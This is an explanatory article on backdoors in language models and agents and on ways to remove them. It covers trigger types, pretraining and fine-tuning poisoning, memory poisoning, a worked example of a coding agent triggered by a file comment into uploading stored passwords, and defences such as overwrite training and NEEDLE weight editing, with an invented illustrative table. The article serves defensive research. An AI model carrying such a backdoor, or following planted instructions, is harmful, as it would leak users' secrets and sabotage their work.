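# Removing backdoors from language models, and whether removal holds when the model runs as an agent

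## What a backdoor is and what counts as removing it

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour stored in the model's weights that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally, so a standard test of its abilities doesn't reveal the backdoor. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first attack of this kind to 2017, when researchers trained an image classifier to mislabel any picture with a small patch on it. In a language model the hidden behaviour can be an insult, a refusal, insecure code or, when the model controls tools, a command. Anyone who wants to deploy a downloaded model of uncertain origin needs to know whether training or editing can remove such behaviour, and whether it stays removed once the model is in use.

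A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it continues a text. A developer first sets them in pretraining, on a very large body of text, then adjusts them in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. *LoRA* (2021) reported that this cut the number of trained parameters 10,000-fold for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. B and A make up an adapter, a separate file that people share online and merge into a model they already have. Either kind of fine-tuning can insert a backdoor or be used to try to remove one.

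An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. A trajectory is the full record of one task, including its messages, tool calls and results. Suppose an agent is repairing software and opens a file containing a short comment that looks left over from testing. After reading the comment, the agent issues a command that uploads the project's stored passwords to an outside server. Without the comment, it would have run the test script and carried on with the repair. The comment is the trigger, and the upload command is the target behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built and studied agents with this fault in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

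A trigger can be a fixed string or a broader pattern in the input. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers such as a misspelt word, a rare token, a sentence structure, a switch to archaic English, a change of punctuation and a sequence of questions over several turns. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats triggers as conditional patterns. It also distinguishes backdoors from safety drift, in which a model becomes generally less careful, or more prone to refuse, after fine-tuning, without any trigger. The two can occur together, but a general loss of caution is not evidence of a backdoor.

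### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Attackers can plant a backdoor as early as pretraining, because developers collect pretraining data from the open web and cannot read it all. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of it. They then trained each model to act as a command-line agent, using only clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. It never did so on a separate set of ordinary shell tasks. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, so their general abilities had not suffered. An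 attack can require only a small number of poisoned documents, about 250 in the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

A second way to plant a backdoor is through fine-tuning data. A developer who buys or downloads trajectories may receive some in which a trigger precedes a malicious action. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent work on live websites and train a cheaper model on the record. An attacker who controls one of those websites can corrupt the training set without direct access to it by hiding instructions in a page. When the teacher follows them, the bad trajectory becomes part of the training data.

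A developer can also start from a published checkpoint (a saved copy of someone else's weights) that already contains the backdoor, as the defender does in the coding example. Developers commonly build on other people's weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor made by further training another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. They do not suggest that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. Shared LoRA adapters, which are smaller files, carry the same risk.

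Finally, an attacker with access to the weights can edit them. *BadEdit* (2024) did this by writing the link between trigger and target behaviour into a model's parameters as if it were a fact. Opinions differ on how much this route still matters. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost their effect on modern open ones. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model devise and make the edits, and the edited models showed the target behaviour on 99.2% of triggered inputs on average. They tested only three models, of roughly 3 billion parameters or fewer, and only on film and business reviews, so the result is weak evidence about large agents, but it does show that weight editing can achieve more than the older attacks did.

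A poisoned memory can produce the same symptom without any change to the model's weights. Many agents keep a store of documents or past cases, retrieve the records most similar to each new request and give them to the model as examples. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few malicious records in such stores and, without any training, searched for a trigger phrase that would cause the agent to retrieve them. Retrieval returned the planted records for 82% of triggered requests, and the attack succeeded from end to end in 63%. Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor, but replacing the model with a clean one would not remove it, because the new model would read the same records. NIST groups the poisoning of knowledge stores with indirect prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in material that a model will read.

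The attacker may not need direct access to the memory store, which Chen and colleagues assumed. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that gets past the steps by which an agent selects and rewrites what it remembers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, adds skills (packaged instructions and scripts) and workflows to the list of places where a fault can lie dormant. It is therefore sensible to run the suspect coding model with an empty memory and no added skills before attempting a repair. If the comment still triggers the upload, the fault is in the weights.

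### What removal means

Boisvert and colleagues describe a backdoored agent as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with two branches. For an observation *o* and a trigger *t*:

π(*o*) = π†(*o*) if *t* is in *o*, and π\*(*o*) otherwise,

where π† is the malicious branch and π\* the ordinary one. A successful repair leaves the ordinary branch in charge everywhere. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, express this as two conditions. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the suspect model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, let *p*′ be the same for the repaired model, and let τ(*x*) be the prompt with the trigger inserted. The repair should achieve

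*p*′(*y* | τ(*x*)) ≈ *p*(*y* | *x*)

*p*′(*y* | *x*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *x*).

The first line requires the repaired model to respond to a prompt with the trigger the way the suspect model responds to the same prompt without it. The second requires the repaired model to respond to prompts without the trigger as the suspect model did. In the coding example, *x* is everything the agent has read so far. When the comment is in the file, the repaired agent should run the test script, as the suspect agent did when the comment was absent.

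This requires more than stopping the upload. An agent that reads the comment and then deletes a folder or stops work has lost the target behaviour but still fails the first condition. The definition is less strict about clean inputs. There it compares the repaired model with the suspect model, because Kim and colleagues assume the defender does not have the model from before the attack, so any other defect in the suspect model may remain.

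The first condition fits best when the trigger has no meaning of its own. If the trigger is a file path, even an agent without a backdoor has to use the path in its answer, so its commands will change with the path. The fair comparison is then a prompt with a harmless substitute in the same place. Hu and colleagues included such a control for their rare-string trigger, replacing it with a neutral identifier.

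For the second condition, Kim and colleagues measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models on responses to clean prompts. At each position, they sum *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*p*′(*v*)) over all next tokens *v*, then average the sums over positions. A value of zero means that both models give every token the same probability. KL divergence can detect changes that a benchmark score misses, such as a new tone or different refusal behavior.

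Several related defences can work without removing the backdoor from the model. Detection establishes that a model has a backdoor, or identifies the training examples that put it there. An input filter blocks prompts that seem to contain a trigger. Other methods act during generation, either replacing suspicious tokens with the help of a clean reference model (a related model known to be free of the backdoor) or shifting the model's internal activations each time it runs. Kim and colleagues count these generation-time methods as removal in their survey of earlier work, although their formal definition requires modified parameters. That narrower definition is more useful to someone taking over a model, because a filter protects only the deployment that includes it, and anyone who copies the weights to another server copies the backdoor too.

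### Measuring a repair

Three measures describe the results of most experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it shows that behaviour; Kim and colleagues call it the accidental trigger rate. Utility is how well the model does its ordinary tasks on untriggered inputs. For coding agents, it is usually the share of software issues they resolve.

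Zhan and colleagues measured the first two on 100 partly completed trajectories, each with and without the comment inserted. They let the agent continue each version once and checked whether it issued the upload command. They measured utility separately, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues.

The following table gives invented figures for a suspect coding agent and three attempted repairs. The figures assume 100 triggered and 100 clean test cases for each, so every count is also a percentage. The last column is not one of the standard rates.

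| | Uploads, triggered cases (ASR) | Uploads, clean cases (FTR) | Tasks completed, clean cases (utility) | Tasks completed, triggered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 96 | 1 | 62 | 2 |
| Repair A | 3 | 0 | 61 | 60 |
| Repair B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Repair C | 0 | 0 | 62 | 5 |

Repair A comes close to removal. ASR falls from 96% to 3%, and the agent completes 61 clean tasks, down from 62. Repair B has a slightly lower ASR and would rank above A on ASR alone, but its utility falls from 62% to 9%. The upload has stopped because the agent can hardly produce a working command of any kind.

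Repair C is perfect on all three standard rates, but the fourth column shows that the agent fails to do its job when the comment appears. It no longer uploads anything, so the attacker can't steal passwords. But the trigger still controls the agent, and the attacker can use it to stop the work.

A milder version of Repair B occurs in practice. Kim and colleagues tested CROW, a defence that fine-tunes a model while penalising abrupt changes between successive layers, against six backdoors. On Gemma-3-4B, it cut mean ASR from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the repaired models lost 14.8% of their measured capability on average, and their rate of harmful responses rose by almost 20 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B, the repaired models lost less capability (4.5%), but mean ASR remained at 63%.

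An ASR also depends on how the testers measured it. Zero uploads in 100 cases, as in Repair C, is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The number of attempts also matters. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt by Repair A's agent had an independent 3% chance of an upload, the chance of at least one upload in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.97³², or about 62%. The trigger's position can also change the result. One 7-billion-parameter agent that Zhan and colleagues had fine-tuned on clean data had an ASR of 20% when the comment was at a random point in the trajectory and 2% when it was at the first possible point.

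To show whether a repair reduces utility, a test must be one on which the model scores high enough beforehand for a drop to be measurable. Before that clean fine-tuning, the same backdoored 7-billion-parameter model resolved only 13 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks (4.3%). A repair that left it unable to solve any of them would lower the score by just 13 tasks, and moderate damage might not be detectable.

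### What the defender has to work with

Which removal methods a defender can use depends first on their access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues distinguish defenders who hold all the parameters, those who hold only an adapter, those who can see the probabilities of output tokens, and those who see only the final text. The last two groups cannot remove a backdoor and have to rely on filters and monitoring. A defender who received a suspect adapter as a separate file can simply discard it and return to the base model.

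Defenders also differ in whether they know the trigger. Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it, so the defender can write any number of triggered prompts and test the first condition directly. Most defenders lack this knowledge, but a defender may have seen the malicious response without knowing its cause. If a network log shows that the coding agent uploaded the password file, the defender knows the target behaviour, but the trigger could be anything the agent had read up to that moment.

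A clean reference model allows comparisons, for example between the suspect model's weights and those of the base model it was built from. But the base model is a clean reference only if the backdoor entered later, and experiments by Hu and colleagues show that a backdoor can enter during pretraining.

The remaining item is clean data from the agent's own domain. For a coding agent, that means trajectories of solved software issues, including the tool calls and results that general chat examples lack. Li and colleagues warn that a defence can fail or even backfire when the defender's examples of harmful behaviour do not match what the attacker planted. The data must also be clean, and trajectories that a teacher agent gathered on the open web may be poisoned.

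A company that has just downloaded a coding model would typically have the full weights, a base model it believes to be clean, and some trajectories from its own projects. It would not have the trigger or an example of the malicious response. After an incident, it can get the response from the log of the upload, and it may find the trigger comment by searching the files the agent had opened.

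## Removal when the trigger or the malicious response is known

Removal is much easier when the defender has found the trigger comment, because they can put it into training examples and compare the model's internal activations with and without it. If they know only the upload command, they have fewer options, but one training method can start from the command alone.

### Recovering the trigger

A defender may be able to extract the trigger from the suspect model before an incident occurs. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner based on two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data, so simple prompting can make them reproduce one, including the trigger and the target response. Triggers also have characteristic effects on a model's output probabilities and on its attention, the mechanism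 by which it draws on earlier tokens. The scanner samples text from the model, looks for recurring strings and ranks them by these effects.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Flagging a model is easier than recovering its exact trigger, so a defender would probably get a usable trigger in fewer than 88% of cases. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%.

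Sampling is less promising when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried sampling alone on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book. It would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

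In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the target behaviour and wants to find a trigger with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper on trigger reconstruction by Tao and colleagues, but that paper appeared at a computer vision conference, and Kim and colleagues give no recovery rate for language models.

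An approximate version of the trigger might be enough to reproduce the harmful behavior. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A repair based on one wording could therefore leave others active, so the defender should test variants too. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, and then only the exact trigger will help.

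### Training the model to ignore the trigger

The most direct use of a known trigger is overwrite training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, take ordinary prompts with good answers, insert the trigger into each prompt and leave the answer as it was. They then fine-tune the model on these pairs. With *y* as the clean answer and the rest of the notation as before, the training minimises

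−Σ log *p*′(*y* | τ(*x*)).

For the coding agent, an example would be a trajectory in which it opens a file containing the comment and then runs the test script. An older approach to unlearning lowers the probability of the bad response. Li, Chen and colleagues argue against it because a triggered response can include both a useful answer and the malicious part, and the training would suppress both.

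Kim and colleagues tested overwrite training on two models of about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They tested six backdoors in each model, pairing each of three target behaviours with each of two triggers. The behaviours were an insult, a fixed refusal, and inserting a fake API key (a password for a web service) into requested code. The triggers were a made-up word and a line giving the current year. Overwrite training on 100 examples cut ASR to 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor, but ASR stayed between 84% and 91.5% for the API key backdoors.

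The choice of examples probably explains the failure. Kim and colleagues put the trigger into 100 general instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. But the code-injection backdoor activates only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code, and the attack's training data included triggered non-coding prompts with normal answers. The suspect model would therefore already have answered most of the 100 prompts properly, leaving little for the training to correct. Kim and colleagues did not try overwrite training with triggered coding prompts. For an agent, a sensible approach would be to place the trigger in trajectories that resemble those where the malicious command appeared.

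Li, Chen and colleagues extend overwrite training to a defender who has seen the malicious response but does not know the trigger. Their method, SANDE, first learns a substitute for the trigger, which they call a parrot prompt. This consists of several vectors that enter the model in front of the prompt, in the same form as the vectors that represent words. They need not correspond to any real word. The defender freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the vectors *q*, minimising

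−Σ log *p*(*r* | *q*, *x*),

where *r* is the observed malicious response. When *q* reliably produces *r*, the defender freezes *q* and trains the model to give the clean answer *y* to the prompt with *q* in front of it. A version called SANDE-P uses only a fragment of the response, for a defender who has not seen all of it.

The method assumes that the real trigger and the parrot prompt act through the same part of the model. If the parrot prompt produces the response in a different way, overwriting it could leave the real trigger working. Li, Chen and colleagues report that overwrite training and SANDE removed backdoors with little loss of utility, but their experiments used one fixed trigger and one fixed insult, on Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b. They also assume that the malicious text comes at the start of the response. An agent that explains its next step before issuing a command would not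 meet that assumption.

Defenders can also collect triggered inputs as they arrive. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, run a detector on the model's inputs and use the flagged ones for unlearning. The detector compares each input's internal activations with those of clean inputs, and checks whether the changes from layer to layer follow one dominant direction more closely than usual. It combines the two measures into a score and flags inputs that exceed a threshold, set so that about 5% of clean inputs would also be flagged.

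For the unlearning step, DUP uses two copies of the suspect model. One, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, has trainable LoRA matrices. With *D* for the KL divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's on flagged inputs, and *C* for the student's ordinary training loss on clean, labelled examples, the defender minimises

−λ₁*D* + λ₂*C*.

The first term pushes the student away from the suspect model's behavior on flagged inputs, and the second keeps the student accurate on clean ones. Both terms are necessary. When Hu, Ding and colleagues dropped the second term, the attack success rate fell to zero but the model became unusable, much as with Repair B.

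On film reviews, DUP reduced ASR to between 0% and 5.8% across four models and four kinds of trigger, and accuracy on clean reviews was between 83.5% and 92%. The triggers included a sentence structure and a biblical style, which are harder to detect than a rare word. The detector missed 44% of the reviews with the sentence-structure trigger on BERT, an older and much smaller model, and 24% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but unlearning on the reviews it flagged still worked.

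These were all classification tasks, which suit the method. A film review is either positive or negative, so pushing the model away from the attacker's label leaves only the right one. A coding agent has many alternatives to the upload command, and the first term does not push the model towards the useful ones. The agent might stop uploading and still fail to repair the software, as in Repair C. DUP also needs triggered inputs to flag, so the attacker must have at least tried to use the backdoor.

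Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also use a frozen teacher, but they train the student to copy it. The teacher sees the prompt without the trigger. The student sees the prompt both with and without the trigger, and learns to match the teacher's predictions in both cases. In the notation used for the definition of removal, the defender minimises

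KL(*p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*′(· | τ(*x*))) + β KL(*p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*′(· | *x*)),

where *p* is the frozen suspect model, *p*′ is the student and β sets the weight of the second term. The two terms correspond exactly to the two conditions that a repair should meet. Because the suspect model supplies the answers, the defender needs prompts but no clean reference model and no written answers. It also means that the student has no reason to pick up the style of an outside dataset.

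Unlike the language models discussed so far, masked diffusion models start with an entirely blank answer and fill in many positions at once over several steps. This makes a trigger easier to locate. Wang and colleagues blank out each token of a prompt in turn and give it a high score if blanking it changes the predicted answer a lot and the surrounding words do little to predict it. On triggered inputs, the highest-scoring token was the trigger more than 99% of the time.

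Wang and colleagues then trained each of 40 backdoored models on 512 prompts. The mean attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the quality of answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average went from 3.57 to 3.56. The largest drop in any group was from 3.76 to 3.38. The teams that devised the attacks had reported that the backdoors survived both clean fine-tuning and BEEAR, a defence designed for ordinary language models. Nothing in the training loss is specific to masked diffusion, so the same approach could be used on an ordinary model with a known trigger, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

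### Editing the weights with NEEDLE

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, changes the weights by a formula, without gradient-based training. The formula acts on the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token. Each layer adds to this vector twice, first from attention and then from a feed-forward network called the MLP. Each addition has the form *Wz*, where *z* is a vector of internal activations and *W* is an output matrix.

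Suppose the backdoor acts through one direction in the residual stream, given by a unit vector *b*. A component that adds *Wz* to the residual stream contributes *b*ᵀ*Wz* along this direction. If the defender changes *W* so that *b*ᵀ*W* = 0, the component adds nothing along *b* for any input.

To estimate *b*, Kim and colleagues take 100 ordinary prompts and a triggered version of each. They record the residual stream at every layer while the model responds and average it over all the response tokens. This gives a mean μₜ for the triggered responses and a mean μₒ for the ordinary ones. For each layer, they compute

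δ = μₜ − μₒ

*b̃* = δ − (μₒᵀδ / ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ

*b* = *b̃* / ‖*b̃*‖.

The second line removes the part of the difference that points the same way as ordinary activity, so the edit interferes less with ordinary responses. In a simplified version of the method on Gemma, estimating the direction from the last token of the prompt left ASR at 100%, while averaging over all the response tokens reduced it to 5.5%.

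For refusal backdoors, the difference between a refusal and a normal answer mostly reflects refusal in general. Kim and colleagues instead run the same ordinary answer through the model twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered one.

When Kim and colleagues removed only the backdoor direction *b* from a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, its rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. That direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse dangerous requests, so the edit also weakened its refusals.

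NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix *R*. The first comes from the mean difference between refused and compliant responses to harmful prompts. The other three capture the main ways individual pairs of responses differ from that mean. The columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, the identity matrix.

Kim and colleagues checked that these directions affect refusal. On harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, removing all four from the activations at one layer cut the refusal rate from 95% to 18%. Removing equally large random components left it between 56% and 81%. On Qwen, the rate fell from 96% to 44%, while the random controls left it between 73% and 81%.

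The edit to each output matrix is

*u* = (*I* − *RR*ᵀ)*b*

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖².

Here *u* is the part of *b* outside the refusal directions. The edit must satisfy *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, which removes the backdoor component, and *R*ᵀ*W*′ = *R*ᵀ*W*, which leaves the refusal components unchanged.

For the first constraint, write *P* = *I* − *RR*ᵀ, so that *u* = *Pb*. Since *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, *P* is symmetric and *PP* = *P*. It follows that *b*ᵀ*u* = *b*ᵀ*Pb* = *b*ᵀ*P*ᵀ*Pb* = ‖*u*‖², and so

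*b*ᵀ*W*′ = *b*ᵀ*W* − (*b*ᵀ*u*)(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖² = *b*ᵀ*W* − *b*ᵀ*W* = 0.

For the second, *R*ᵀ*u* = *R*ᵀ*b* − *R*ᵀ*RR*ᵀ*b* = *R*ᵀ*b* − *R*ᵀ*b* = 0. The term the edit subtracts therefore has no refusal component, so *R*ᵀ*W*′ = *R*ᵀ*W*.

A small example has three dimensions, one refusal direction and one column of *W*. Let *R* = (1, 0, 0), *b* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the column *w* = (1, 2, 3). The overlap between *b* and *R* is 0.6, so *u* = (0, 0.8, 0) and ‖*u*‖² = 0.64. The column's backdoor component is *b*ᵀ*w* = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. NEEDLE gives

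*w*′ = (1, 2, 3) − (0, 0.8, 0) × 2.2/0.64 = (1, −0.75, 3).

The new backdoor component is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1. Plain ablation, which subtracts *b*(*b*ᵀ*w*), gives

(1, 2, 3) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.32, 0.24, 3).

This also has no backdoor component, but the refusal component has gone from 1 to −0.32.

This protection makes the edit larger. NEEDLE changed the column by 2.75, compared with 2.2 for plain ablation, because it divides by the length of *u*, which shrinks as *b* overlaps more with the refusal directions. Kim and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.86 for the refusal backdoor on Qwen. At that value, *u* has a length of about 0.51, so the edit is roughly twice as large as with plain ablation. If *b* lay entirely within the refusal directions, *u* would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

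The proof covers each matrix separately, but an edit to one layer also changes the activations that reach the next. Refusal components can drift as a result, even though every matrix satisfies the second constraint. NEEDLE deals with this by editing layers 12 to 34 in order and correcting the drift at each one. After editing a layer's two output matrices, it runs the partly edited model and measures *d*, the difference between the original and current refusal components, at four points in each of several hundred prompts and responses. It then adds a correction *VC* to the MLP matrix, where

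*V* = *R* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*R*) / ‖*u*‖².

This choice gives *b*ᵀ*V* = 0 and *R*ᵀ*V* = *I*, so the correction can adjust the refusal components without restoring the backdoor component. In the example, *V* = (1, −0.75, 0). Adding 0.1 × *V* to the edited column raises its refusal component to 1.1 and leaves the backdoor component at zero.

The matrix *C* determines how much correction each activation vector *z* receives. NEEDLE fits it by ridge regression, which minimises

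Σ ‖*Cz* − *d*‖² + λ‖*C*‖².

The first part makes the correction match the measured drift. The second part penalises large coefficients, which is necessary because *C* has more coefficients than the data can determine. After the correction, *R*ᵀ times the MLP matrix equals *R*ᵀ*W* + *C*, so the second constraint no longer holds for that matrix. NEEDLE drops this constraint to keep the model's actual refusal activity close to what it was.

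### How well NEEDLE worked

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with overwrite training and three methods that do not use the trigger: clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components and then fine-tunes the model. The table below gives the ASR (%) on 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor. Before any defence, the ASR was between 97.5% and 100%.

| Model, behaviour and trigger | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Overwrite training | CROW | BD-VAX |
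|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult, word | 3.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma, insult, year | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma, refusal, word | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 96.5 |
| Gemma, refusal, year | 6.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemma, code, word | 0.0 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 2.5 | 29.5 |
| Gemma, code, year | 0.0 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen, insult, word | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
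| Qwen, insult, year | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, refusal, word | 11.5 | 92.0 | 0.5 | 92.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen, refusal, year | 15.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 93.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, code, word | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 95.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, code, year | 0.0 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 33.0 |

NEEDLE was the only method that worked reasonably well in all twelve cases. Its advantage was largest on code injection, the behaviour closest to the suspect coding agent's, although CROW did almost as well on Gemma. The comparison with overwrite training is not quite fair, because Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to estimate NEEDLE's backdoor direction for the code injection attacks but gave overwrite training only general instructions. Overwrite training did better on the refusal backdoors, where NEEDLE can remove less because it has to preserve refusal.

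The next table gives the average side effects, with Gemma first and Qwen second in each cell. A negative capability loss means that capability improved. The KL averages exclude code injection.

| | Mean ASR (%) | KL divergence, clean prompts | Capability loss (%) | Change in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7 / 5.0 | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.5 / 0.7 | +4.0 / −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 / 65.4 | 0.54 / 0.57 | −0.8 / −2.0 | +1.4 / −2.4 |
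| Overwrite training | 29.4 / 29.6 | 0.50 / 0.55 | −0.7 / −1.9 | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 / 63.3 | 0.64 / 0.38 | 14.8 / 4.5 | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 / 27.8 | 0.73 / 0.69 | −1.6 / −3.9 | +6.5 / +1.4 |

NEEDLE changed the models' ordinary output far less than the other methods did. The gap was narrower on code injection, where NEEDLE's KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.03, against roughly 0.05 to 0.18 for the others. The capability scores cover general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and following instructions. Three of the fine-tuning methods improved these scores slightly, perhaps because clean examples restored some of the ability lost in the poisoned training. On two separate coding tests, the models with code-injection backdoors scored between 2.4 points lower and 6.7 points higher after NEEDLE.

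The harmful response rate changed very differently from one attack to another, which the averages don't show. Qwen's apparent improvement comes mostly from one insult backdoor, where the rate fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five backdoors, the rate rose by about 1 percentage point on average. On Gemma with the word-triggered refusal backdoor, the rate rose from 6.8% to 15.9%. Part of that rise may be a return to normal, since a backdoor that produces refusals can also prevent harmful answers.

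The choice of which layers to edit involves another trade-off. For the word-triggered insult backdoor on Gemma, editing every layer lowered ASR from 3% to 0% but raised capability loss from 0.2% to about 4%. In further tests of the same attack, NEEDLE reduced ASR from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the attacker had used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the ASR remaining after NEEDLE was 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen.

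A low ASR does not establish that the model now responds normally to triggered prompts. For code injection, Kim and colleagues counted only responses that contained the exact fake key, so they would have missed a different malicious line. They also measured capability only without the trigger, so they would have missed a fault like Repair C's. Their plots of internal activations provide some evidence that the edit restored normal responses. After the edit, the activations for triggered and ordinary responses coincided for the refusal backdoor on Gemma. For the insult backdoor, the trigger still had a small effect along the refusal directions.

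NEEDLE also depends on the backdoor lying largely along one direction at each layer. The results suggest this was true of the twelve backdoors, and the directions seem to be specific to each attack. When Kim and colleagues translated them into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" from the insult directions, and "KEY", "PRIVATE" and "SECRET" from the code-injection directions. But these backdoors were simple, with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. An attacker who expected this defence could try to spread the behaviour over several directions, and Kim and colleagues did not test such an attack.

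*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a more complicated mechanism in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the residual stream, and others tracked the new language later on. Removing certain residual-stream features suppressed the switch, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control it. NEEDLE estimates most of its directions from the model's responses and does not edit the first eleven layers. An edited model might therefore still detect the trigger, and further training could reconnect that signal to the old behaviour. Kim and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

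## Removal by further training when the trigger is unknown

A defender who has just downloaded a coding model and has had no incident knows neither the comment that triggers the upload nor the upload command, but can still train the model further. The easiest option is to train it on clean examples in the hope of removing the backdoor. Safety training, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests, might also remove it. Two more specialised methods, BEEAR and CROW, target the changes that a trigger is likely to cause inside the model.

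### Clean fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor because the backdoor shares weights with the model's ordinary skills. Each training step changes those weights to improve the answers to clean examples, even if the change damages the backdoor. After enough steps, the trigger may no longer produce the target behaviour.

But training corrects only the errors that its examples bring out. If no example contains the trigger, the model doesn't show the target behaviour during training, and nothing pushes against it. In the notation used earlier, clean fine-tuning minimises

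−Σ log *p*′(*y* | *x*),

which contains no τ(*x*). A model can reach a very low value here and still fail the first condition of a repair, which concerns prompts with the trigger.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the loss on the attacker's triggered examples while fine-tuning models with four different backdoors. It used all the available clean examples so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. For three of the four attacks, the loss on triggered examples stayed low throughout, so the backdoor kept working. Moving the weights further from their starting values helped remove the backdoors without harming clean performance.

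How far training moves the weights may also explain an older disagreement about whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues that carefully designed fine-tuning removes a backdoor within a few passes through the data and preserves utility. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning was largely ineffective, whichever part of the network was trained. Another study it covers found that fine-tuning had hardly changed the size of the weights. One proposed remedy was to reset part of the network to random values before fine-tuning. This is much less attractive for a large language model, because a defender with a few hundred trajectories could not retrain what the reset destroyed.

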